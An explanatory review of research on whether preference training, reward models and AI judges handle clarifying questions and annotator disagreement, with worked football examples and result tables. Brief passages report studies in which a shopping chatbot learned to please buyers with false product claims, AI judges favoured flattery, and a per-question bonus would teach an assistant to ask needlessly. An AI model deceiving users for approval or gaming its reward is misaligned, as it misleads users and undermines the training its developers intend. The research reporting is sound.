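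These rates of asking, from zero to 52 percent, aren't comparable with the 2 percent in the chat logs, so they don't show a rise over time. The agents had a dedicated tool for asking and tasks that researchers had deliberately left incomplete, which made questions far more warranted than in a chatbot's reply to an ordinary request. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the same tasks and the same tool, and still asked at different rates. If both went through preference training, as assistants of this kind normally do, that training doesn't by itself determine how often an assistant asks.

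Developers can also deliberately train assistants to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous. In an analysis of 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

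Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be needless or badly timed, and that some may result from features such as a planning mode. Claude classified only 13 percent of the stops as clarifying vague or incomplete requests, and 35 percent as offering a choice between approaches.

OpenAI's recent changes to ChatGPT concern a different kind of question. In May, the company said its new model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A user could welcome that change and still want ChatGPT to ask which sport they mean by "football".

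Researchers would need versions of the same assistant from before and after preference training to find out whether that training reduces clarifying questions in current assistants. Shaikh and colleagues could make this comparison in 2023 because they used open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release only the finished versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so outsiders can count how often these assistants ask questions but can't tell which part of the training is responsible.

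## Do reward models and AI judges notice that annotators disagree?

Reward models and AI judges mostly don't detect when annotators disagree. Standard reward models favour one reply about as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree, and AI judges pick a winner about as often. Reward models that predict how much opinions vary, as well as their average, do somewhat better. In two studies from autumn 2026, language models were less certain or disagreed more over material that divides people. No published test appears to show whether recent AI judges still give clarifying questions low scores.

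### How one score hides a split

Suppose five annotators score replies to the football request from 1 to 5. The three who follow the NFL give the reply that names Burrow a 5, the two who follow soccer give it a 1, and all five give the clarifying question a 3. The same people then score two similar explanations of how vaccines work, and two of them find explanation A slightly better than B.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
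|---|---|---|---|
| Football: direct answer | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3.4 | 1.96 |
| Football: clarifying question | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Vaccines: explanation A | 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3.4 | 0.49 |
| Vaccines: explanation B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

By majority vote, the direct answer wins 3 to 2 and explanation A wins 2 to 0 with three ties, so the training data records a win for each. Averaging the scores doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the gap is 0.4 in both. A reward model that outputs one number per reply can't represent that the direct answer suited three people and failed two, while explanation A was only slightly better.

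Training on every vote has limited benefit because the reward difference doesn't distinguish annotators who firmly disagree from annotators who are nearly indifferent. If three of five annotators prefer the direct answer, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best with a reward difference of about 0.41, which means a 60 percent chance that an annotator picks the direct answer. The best fit would be the same if all five were nearly indifferent and each picked the direct answer 60 percent of the time.

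### Hidden context

In the football example, the reward model is given the request and the replies but not which sport each annotator follows. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't in the model's input. This includes differences in the instructions annotators received and random variation in one person's choices.

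When annotators' preferences depend on information the reward model isn't given (hidden context), a standard reward model provably ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to the alternatives. When there are only two replies, the one most annotators prefer ranks higher.

That can produce a bad result when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, so most users have slightly less to read, but poorer students miss information they badly need.

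The decision model from earlier gives a similar result for clarifying questions. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, having to correct a mistake subtracts 0.5 and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Naming Burrow is then worth 1 to the three NFL fans and 0.5 to the two soccer fans, or 0.8 on average. The clarifying question is worth 0.9 to everyone. The question is better on average, but the reward model ranks the direct answer first because three of the five annotators prefer it.

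Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value of a reply from comparisons alone, because a vote records which reply someone prefers but not by how much. Numerical scores can solve that problem, though their average still hides how much annotators disagree.

### How decisive are standard reward models?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models behave this way. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the merged labels or every annotator's label as a separate example. They measured how strongly each model favoured one reply over the other on pairs not used in training. The table shows the average probability that the Bradley-Terry models gave to the reply they ranked higher.

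| Type of pair | MultiPref, merged labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, merged labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

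Training on all labels made the models less decisive, but by about as much on pairs where annotators agreed as on pairs where they diverged. The models were less decisive about ties. They seem to have learned to recognize when two replies are about equally good, but not when people disagree strongly about which is better.

The researchers also measured how well the reward models could detect divisive pairs, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They should have scored well above 0.5 if small reward differences were a sign of disagreement.

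The test sets contained only 74 and 69 pairs with significant preferences on both sides. If the models had to identify those pairs, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so the results are consistent with guessing and don't show that the models did worse than chance.

### What reward models learn about questions

A reward model that doesn't account for disagreement usually learns what the majority prefers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such preferences in seven public datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks down the difference between two replies into a few recognisable features. They then measured how well each feature predicted which reply annotators preferred, controlling for length.

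One of the datasets was HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built from human comparisons. Giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised a reply's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14. This is better evidence of what people prefer than the earlier count of questions in UltraFeedback, which an AI judge labeled. But a 7-point effect is small enough that many annotators must have chosen the reply that asked questions.

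Movva and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on these labels may learn to avoid any uncertainty, even though the annotators may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. Reward models seem to have a related bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested preferred a direct wrong answer to one that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. These tests used hedged answers, so they don't show how the models would score a clarifying question such as "Do you mean soccer or American football?"

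Movva and colleagues also measured which preferences differ from person to person. The Community Alignment dataset records who gave each label, so they could estimate a separate weight for each annotator. Annotators disagreed most about the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most disliked the paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred them. With enough labels per person, the same method could show whether some annotators consistently favour clarifying questions.

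### Predicting a mean and a variance

A reward model can also output two numbers for each reply, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a range of opinion instead of a single score. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each annotator's reward for a reply is a random draw from a normal distribution. The probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

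where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. The standard deviation represents disagreement, not a shortage of data, so collecting more labels wouldn't make it disappear.

The researchers tried this on HH-RLHF, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which was which. The share of the variation in reward that the text could explain was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected a conflict in the combined dataset, although that is easier than finding the particular pairs that divide people.

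A weakness of this version is that it learns only from which reply won, and a single pair's wins and losses can't determine both the gap between the means and the combined standard deviation. A gap of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 2 predicts that A will win 60 percent of the time, and so does a gap of 0.125 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by also using how strongly annotators preferred a reply. In their model, the difference between two rewards follows the distribution

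rA − rB ~ Normal(μA − μB, σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

The last term accounts for annotators' tendency to give similar replies similar scores. During training, the correlation ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that the researchers chose by testing. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A. Differences below −0.5 count as preferences for B on the same scale. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label is close to the actual share.

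For the five annotators above, the method distinguishes the two pairs, which a single score does not. The mean difference is 0.4 for both pairs, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 2 for football and 0.5 for vaccines. Here, A is the direct answer in one pair and explanation A in the other.

| Predicted label | Football | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 29% | 1% |
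| A slightly better | 19% | 41% |
| Tie | 19% | 54% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 4% |
| B significantly better | 17% | Under 1% |

To flag divisive pairs, the researchers compared the gap between the means with the two standard deviations, because a small gap and large standard deviations suggest disagreement. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict how many annotators will give a reply each score from 1 to 5. A reply counts as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

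| Reward model | AUROC: MultiPref | AUROC: HelpSteer2 | Accuracy: MultiPref | Accuracy: HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.663 | 0.683 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.648 | 0.678 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
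| Five score classes | – | 0.648 | – | 0.659 |

Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model detected disagreement better than the standard models and matched them on accuracy, measured as how often a model ranked the annotator's chosen reply higher. On HelpSteer2, though, its AUROC was barely above the earlier method's, and the difference could be due to chance.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still too low to reliably identify individual divisive pairs. Suppose 11 percent of pairs have significant preferences on both sides, as in MultiPref, and a developer flags the 10 percent that the detector scores as most divisive. If the scores are normally distributed, only about one in five flagged pairs would be divisive, compared with one in nine if the developer flagged pairs at random. The developer would also miss about four-fifths of the divisive pairs.

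Developers could also use the predicted spread when training the assistant. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored replies by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1 percent of the predicted range, instead of the mean. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply, this reduced the share where the harmful reply outscored the safe one from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness, when they used the version that predicts a probability for each reward level. In the football example, the clarifying question, which everyone gave a 3, would outscore a direct answer that two people gave a 1. But so would any inoffensive reply, including a useless one that everyone gave a 2.

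Padmakumar and colleagues tried an approach that needs no extra annotators. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and required a larger reward gap when its judgments were more one-sided. The training formula adds a margin of 1 if all ten judgments agree, 0.2 if they split six to four, and zero if they split evenly.

To test this, they asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. The correlation between the reward model and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on requests with several correct answers and stayed at about 0.80 on requests with one. The test had only 150 pairs, and the method works only if an AI's repeated judgments vary where people's opinions do.

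### Do AI judges call it a tie?

Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving an AI judge a standard prompt for comparing two replies, with ties allowed. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
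| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Like the reward models, the judge gave more ties when people found the replies equally good, but not when people disagreed strongly. If three of four annotators prefer a reply, a judge that picks it correctly matches the majority view, but its verdict is the same as if all four had agreed.

AI judges sometimes have a clear preference where people have none. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's and AI judges' choices between ordinary replies and versions altered to have a particular flaw. When the flaw was flattery, people chose the altered version about half the time, while the AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

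Something similar may happen with clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues took underspecified requests from the CocoNot dataset and had a judge score replies one at a time, out of 10. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94. CocoNot's own evaluation had accepted all of these replies.

The gap is large, but it doesn't prove bias, because the researchers had no human scores for the same replies. The two kinds of reply may also have come from different requests, and assistants may ask clarifying questions more often when a request is hard to answer well. Still, the judge's ranking is the opposite of crowd workers' usual preference in the earlier test of ambiguous factual questions. Neither comparison included an ordinary direct answer.

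WildBench provides a direct but very small comparison. Among its 50 requests with the highest predicted disagreement, Zhang and colleagues found six underspecified cases, and the clarifying reply lost in five of them. If each result were a coin toss, the clarifying reply would lose at least five of the six about 11 percent of the time.

One of the requests was for three natural-sounding Spanish translations of an odd, suggestive English phrase. GPT-4 Turbo gave three translations for different contexts and scored 8. Gemini 1.5 asked what the phrase meant and scored 2, but it also warned that the phrase was suggestive and that a translation might offend. The judge may have reacted more to the warning than to the question. On the 21 requests in the same group where one assistant complied and another refused, the complying reply won every time.

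These results are also old. The replies came from models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now several generations old, and the judges date from the same period.

### Tests of newer judges

Newer judges can seem decisive but change their preference when the order of the replies changes. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three recent open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judge MultiPref pairs twice, with the replies in opposite orders. The models reversed their preference on 44.6, 24.5 and 23.7 percent of pairs. Running only one order would hide this. A reversal could serve as a warning sign, but Jha doesn't report whether reversals were more common on pairs that divide people.

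Jha also shows that the majority a judge should match depends on whom the developer hired. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts compared each pair of replies. All three judges agreed with the crowd workers more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Even when the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups preferred opposite replies on 9.2 percent of pairs.

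Developers can also look for uncertainty in the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of those probabilities with the spread of human scores. On 1,000 HelpSteer2 examples, the correlation was weak for helpfulness and absent for complexity and verbosity.

More recent results from other tasks are encouraging. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". They were less certain about questions on which three human annotators agreed less. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with one another much more about texts that people also disagreed about.

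Both studies asked models to interpret texts, not to choose between replies. A model might recognise that a court opinion is hard to classify and still prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question. But the second result suggests running several different judges and treating a split among them as a possible sign that people would disagree too.

An AI judge's published rate of agreement with people is little evidence of whether it notices that annotators disagree. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) points out that agreement figures as high as 80 percent come mainly from cases with a clear preference or a usable majority. A judge can do well on those cases and still handle evenly split ones badly.

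### Should benchmarks drop divisive requests?

Zhang and colleagues argue that AI judges are suitable only for requests on which people largely agree. They suggest using their five-class reward model to find a benchmark's divisive requests, so that its developers can remove them or analyse them separately.

The argument for removing divisive requests is that a judge's verdicts on them mean little and may be unfair. For example, a company might reasonably decide that its assistant should always ask a clarifying question when a request is unclear. If the judge prefers lists, that assistant loses points for a policy that many users would like.

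But removal also takes out the requests where a clarifying question could help most. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a study of a benchmark for health advice, missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed about a reply. Medical ambiguity that no further information could resolve made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation, so most disagreement had other causes. Even so, a filter based on disagreement would remove a disproportionate number of cases with missing information.

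The remaining benchmark would also be one-sided, because it would still contain clear requests, where asking a question lowers the score, but few unclear ones, where asking could raise it. An assistant that asked only when it should would score no better than one that never asked, and a single needless question would make it score worse.

Developers can avoid that problem by analysing the divisive requests separately and publishing the results for both groups. The detector's errors would also matter less, because a misclassified request would be counted in the wrong group instead of being left out.

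Another option is to give evaluators the missing information. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, generated questions and answers to accompany 1,881 benchmark requests that language models had identified as needing more context. For "Is coffee good for you?", an evaluator might learn that the user has hypertension. With this context, the average share of human evaluators who sided with the majority rose from 66–71 percent to 71–75 percent, though these increases weren't statistically significant. AI judges' agreement rose by 8 to 11 points, and those increases were significant.

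Some results reversed when the assistants also had the context. Human evaluators preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 to 40 percent without context, but preferred GPT-4o by 53 to 33 percent with it. Context also made the AI judges more decisive than the human evaluators, with ties in under 1 percent of cases compared with 9 to 20 percent.

The researchers provide the missing information, which keeps underspecified requests in the benchmark and gives evaluators a better basis for judging the replies. However, this method doesn't test whether an assistant asks for that information. An evaluator who already knows about the hypertension may even see a question about it as a failure to answer.

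Two benchmarks from 2026 let the assistant ask clarifying questions. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), an AI judge checks whether each message is a question or a final answer. If it is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals more information. If it is an answer, the judge scores it against a complete version of the request that the assistant never saw. A clarifying question can therefore raise the assistant's score by leading to a better answer.

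*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also penalizes the assistant for extra turns. The model K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate, but heavy penalties for taking too many turns made its overall score strongly negative. The benchmark's designers had to decide how much to penalize each turn, which is one of the things annotators disagree about.

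## What changes if annotators judge the whole exchange and not only the first reply?

If annotators judge the whole exchange, they can see what a clarifying question leads to. Models trained on labels from whole exchanges have learned to ask more useful questions, but the evidence comes from simulated users asking factual questions, and hints in the simulated users' replies may explain some of the benefit. No published study appears to have asked people to compare clarifying questions with direct answers by judging whole exchanges, and measured how much they agreed. In related human studies, agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell when annotators judged more of a conversation.

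### How double-turn preferences work

As an alternative to judging a single turn, Zhang, Knox and Choi propose double-turn preferences, in which an annotator answers the clarifying question, reads the reply that follows, and only then compares the result with a direct answer. In their experiments, language models play the annotators. The procedure for each request is as follows:

1. The assistant writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
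2. Each simulated user has an expected answer, which comes from people who answered the same request. A user simulator replies to each clarifying question in a way that points to that answer.
3. The assistant reads the reply and gives that user a final answer.
4. A clarifying question's score is the share of users whose final answer matches the one they expected. A direct answer's score is the share of users who expected it.
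5. The scores rank the seven options, and the ranking supplies preference pairs for DPO. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer wins.

Suppose three users ask who the highest-paid football player is. Two follow the NFL and expect Joe Burrow, and the third follows soccer and expects Cristiano Ronaldo.

| Assistant's first reply | NFL fans end up with | Soccer fan ends up with | Score |
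|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Burrow. | Burrow | Burrow | 2/3 |
| Do you mean soccer or American football? | Burrow | Ronaldo | 3/3 |
| Do you mean this year or last year? | Ronaldo | Ronaldo | 1/3 |

The last question is poor because all three users reply "this year", which doesn't help the assistant identify the sport. The assistant still has to guess, and here it guesses soccer. If it had guessed the NFL, the question would have tied with the direct answer, which counts as a loss. The question about the sport would also have lost if all three users had meant the NFL, since it and the direct answer would both have scored 3/3.

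### What happens to the disagreement

With ordinary labels, the NFL fans would probably choose Burrow and the soccer fan would choose the question about the sport. A majority vote would discard the soccer fan's choice. In the double-turn procedure, the soccer fan lowers the direct answer's score from 3/3 to 2/3, so disagreement about what the request means counts as evidence for asking a clarifying question.

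Annotators may still disagree after seeing the whole exchange. The NFL fans get Burrow whether or not the assistant asks a question, so they may still prefer the direct answer because it takes one less turn. If each annotator picked a favourite, the direct answer would win two to one. The question wins because the procedure counts how many users got the answer they expected. A developer who used human annotators would therefore have to ask them whether each option gave them what they wanted, as well as which they preferred.

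The procedure also gives almost no weight to the effort of answering a question. If 99 of 100 users meant the NFL, a question that separated the two sports would still beat the direct answer by 100/100 to 99/100, even though 99 people would have to answer it for the benefit of one. In the decision model from earlier, where a wrong guess loses 0.5, the question in the three-user example prevents an average loss of about 0.17 (⅓ × 0.5). That justifies asking a person whose c is 0.1 but not a person whose c is 0.2. Double-turn labels can show how often a question helps, but people may still disagree about whether that is often enough to justify asking.

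Annotators' answers can also differ when the question has only one meaning. In the data that Zhang, Knox and Choi used, one annotator gave the weight of a 2004 Chevy Cavalier in kilograms and another gave it in pounds. For a question about who sings in the background of "Gold Digger", some annotators' answers included Ray Charles, but people who later checked the question for ambiguity judged it clear and accepted only Jamie Foxx. In both cases, the procedure would treat the differing answers as coming from two users who wanted different things.

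### Results on factual questions

The researchers trained three small open models on about 65,000 questions from NQ-Open, a dataset of real Google searches with answers that people found on Wikipedia. They tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, which adds labels for ambiguity. 788 of these questions were clear and 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 accepted answers per ambiguous question.

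The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of accepted answers it finds. When a system asks a clarifying question, its final answer counts only if it goes to the user who expected it.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
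| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, but the two kinds of label differed in more than the number of turns. The existing reward model was trained on 3.8 million general comparisons. The double-turn labels came from questions like those in the test and rewarded final answers that matched the expected ones, which is close to what F1 measures. A fairer comparison would have used single-turn labels for the same questions.

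Looking ahead also didn't guarantee an improvement. In another version, the researchers scored each clarifying question by how probable the expected answers became after the user's reply. With Llama 2, this version reached 27.2, slightly below the single-turn reward model.

In the main experiments, one model asked the questions and a separate one gave the final answers. When the researchers merged the two into a single model, as in an ordinary assistant, the double-turn scores fell to 28.7, 34.6 and 31.4.

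After preference training, the models that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so on 56 to 61 percent of questions, up from 12 percent (Llama 2), 40 percent (Llama 3) and 43 percent (Gemma). So preference training can make a model ask more often if the labels reflect what happens after the first reply.

However, these models scored far below the ones that always asked. A developer who chose at random between the always-ask and always-answer systems, asking equally often, could expect scores of roughly 28, 31 and 29, all higher than those of the models that chose for themselves. Those models must therefore have asked weaker questions or given weaker direct answers than the specialised ones, however well they decided when to ask.

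### Ambiguity or hints?

The models were barely better than chance at deciding when to ask a clarifying question. Llama 2's decisions matched the human labels 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random decisions at the same rate of asking. The results were similar for Llama 3 (54.0 against 51.1) and Gemma (54.3 against 52.1). A model that always asked would have matched about 60 percent of the labels, the share of test questions that were ambiguous.

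Llama 2 did better on a second measure, which tested whether it answered directly when the user's question was clear and its own answer was right. It scored 61.9 percent, against 55.4 percent for random decisions. It may have learned something about when a clarifying question would improve its answer, which isn't the same as learning when the user's request is ambiguous.

The training data could explain this. Only about 10 percent of NQ-Open's training questions have more than one distinct answer. Each of the others has one simulated user, so there is no disagreement to learn from, even though some of those questions are ambiguous. With one user, a clarifying question can beat the direct answer only if the direct answer was wrong and the exchange led to the right one.

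Compared with the single-turn reward model, double-turn training also raised F1 more on clear questions (by 6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous ones (by 2.5 to 5.0 points). Better handling of ambiguity should have helped more on the ambiguous ones.

Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers even when the request is clear. But the user simulator has access to the expected answer, so its replies may reveal part of it. The researchers discarded test replies that contained the whole expected answer, but this did not remove partial hints.

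In one of their examples, a user asks when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out. The model asks whether the user means the 2013 film or the 2022 one, and the simulated user picks 2013. The model then correctly answers August 7, 2013, whereas the direct-answer model had said March 2010. A real user who didn't know the release date might not have been able to answer the model's question.

In another example, the user asks who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, and the model asks which individual or organization won it. This repeats the user's own question, a failure that *One More Turn, Less Regret* explicitly warns models against. The simulated user replies, "The individuals who won". The plural suggests more than one winner, and the model names both Kailash Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai. The direct-answer model named only Satyarthi.

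Hints may not explain every case. One question was when *God's Not Dead 3* came out, and the model's clarifying question was whether the user meant the first, second or third film. The simulated user replied that they wanted the release date "on all platforms". The model then gave the right date, while the direct-answer model's date was three days off. The exchange contains no visible clue, so the model may have benefited from another attempt.

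A stricter user simulator would reduce the problem. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) uses one that gives a prewritten reply only if the assistant's question means the same as the one the researchers expected. Otherwise it returns the word "irrelevant". This prevents improvised hints, but it also fails an assistant that asks a good question the researchers didn't anticipate.

Real users may also provide less information than simulated ones. *ProCompNav* (2026) studied AI agents that have to find a particular object from an ambiguous description. In Korean, 89.1 percent of people's open-ended replies were three words or fewer, while the simulated replies were lengthy. All 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions, which they answered in a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds for open-ended ones.

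The simulated users in the double-turn experiments were also cooperative. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes users who are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to clarify. If the soccer fan had replied "just whoever earns the most", even the question about the sport might have scored no better than the direct answer. So training only on cooperative users probably makes clarifying questions look more valuable than they are in practice.

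### When people judge more of the conversation

Double-turn labelling by people would take much more work than ordinary labelling. For one request with six candidate questions, three annotators would have to write 18 replies and read 18 final answers in total.

Each annotator would also need a particular reading of the request in mind, which is easiest if they wrote it. Developers don't always want the same person to write the prompt and label the replies. Lambert describes this as an open question, since separating the roles may help avoid sycophancy (an assistant telling people what they want to hear). But separating them makes it impractical to collect preferences over several turns, because the conversation has to continue in real time.

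The closest human evidence on agreement comes from *Beyond Turing* (2019). Annotators judged a chatbot's reply after seeing either the conversation so far or the conversation plus the user's next message. In all four datasets, they agreed much more when they saw the next message. They were reading someone else's conversation, and the replies weren't specifically clarifying questions. Still, agreement could also rise for the football request, since a user who answers "American football, thanks" has shown that the question made sense.

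Judging a longer stretch of conversation doesn't always help annotators agree. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), annotators rated requests to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When they rated the interaction so far, their average agreement was only 0.20, and the correlation with the users' own ratings was 0.32. Agreement was much higher when annotators rated individual responses, reaching 0.75 even among novices, possibly because rating an interaction means deciding how much an early failure should count against an assistant that later recovers. Annotators would face a similar decision about a tedious clarifying question that led to a good answer.

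Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) found a smaller difference in *InterMT*. Their annotators rated each turn of conversations containing text and images, then rated each conversation as a whole. Agreement was 82.8 to 86.3 percent on the four qualities rated for single turns and 80.6 to 83.7 percent on the five rated for whole conversations. Because the qualities weren't the same at both levels, the drop in agreement may not be due to the length of what people judged.

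Knowing what the user needs may help annotators more than reading more of the conversation. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), showing annotators the whole earlier conversation improved their agreement about whether a reply was relevant, but not about whether it was useful. Showing them an automatically generated statement of what the user needed improved agreement on both. For some requests, giving annotators a key fact, such as which sport the user follows, might therefore provide much of the benefit of a double-turn exchange at lower cost.

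Annotators who see only one turn may also call two replies a tie when later turns would show a difference. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) ranked replies by how simulated conversations turned out, then had two people compare 160 pairs for each of two tasks. When they disagreed with the simulation-based ranking, it was often because they had chosen a tie. The researchers suggest that people couldn't foresee how the conversation would develop.

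*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of a larger change. A user wanted code to split a text file into words but left several details open. An AI judge that looked only at the immediate reply gave a higher helpfulness score to the one that guessed the details and supplied code. When scoring included simulated later turns, the reply that asked about the details scored much higher, because the guessed code turned out to be wrong.

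Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants and rate the interaction every three turns. Ratings of the ordinary assistant fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the two that asked more questions rose. An early rating alone would not have shown this. Each person rated only their own conversation, so the study can't show how much two people would agree about the same exchange.

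People who take part in a conversation can notice different things from people who read it afterwards. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared a chatbot that had extra training on conversations with one that did not. People who chatted with both and picked the better reply at each turn favoured the one with extra training in 93 percent of conversations. People who read pairs of complete conversations favoured it 70 percent of the time. Comparing complete conversations was better for detecting some subtler differences, such as the typical length of replies.

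In the same study, people's final ratings depended more on later turns than on earlier ones. If that also holds for clarifying questions, a good final answer could make annotators forget how annoying the question was. To record both reactions, annotators could rate the question before they see the answer and the whole exchange afterwards.

### When the exchange ends before the outcome

Even someone who sees the whole exchange may not know whether the answer was right. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people who used a shopping chatbot to choose a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

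| Chatbot's training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback given before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, even though they were given after complete conversations. One chatbot had learned to please customers with false claims, such as saying a television had 8K resolution when it didn't, and the difference between the two became clear only from the outcome.

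Human annotators who judge the whole exchange would often be unable to tell whether the final answer is correct. The simulated users in Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiments had an expected answer to check against, but a person who asks who the highest-paid player is usually doesn't know. They can tell whether the final reply is about the right sport, but not whether the salary is correct. Developers could ask annotators whether the assistant understood what they meant and have someone else check the facts.

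## How can training reward useful questions without rewarding needless ones?

Training can reward a clarifying question according to how much the user's reply helps, and penalise questions about requests that were already clear. CIGAsk, a method from September 2026, does both. In its main test, the trained model asked questions about 87 percent of the ambiguous requests, but also about 26 percent of the clear ones. Most of the evidence for such methods comes from simulated users, who answer patiently and know what they want. The few tests with real people have had mixed results.

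### How simple rewards fail

Suppose a developer adds 0.3 to the reward whenever the assistant asks a question. The assistant then scores 1 for answering a clear request correctly and 1.3 for asking a pointless question before answering, so training teaches it to ask every time.

Asking every time can also make the answers worse. Li and colleagues, who developed CIGAsk, tested this approach on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. A model scored 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when it was told to ask about every request first, on a scale where 1 means that its wording matches the right answer exactly.

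Rewarding only the final answer removes the incentive for pointless questions, but the model may never learn that asking helps. Many recent methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same request several times and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If no attempt contains a question, the scores can't be used to tell what a question would have achieved. CIGAsk's starting model never asked a question in testing. After training with a reward for the final answer alone, it asked on only 8.7 percent of ambiguous requests.

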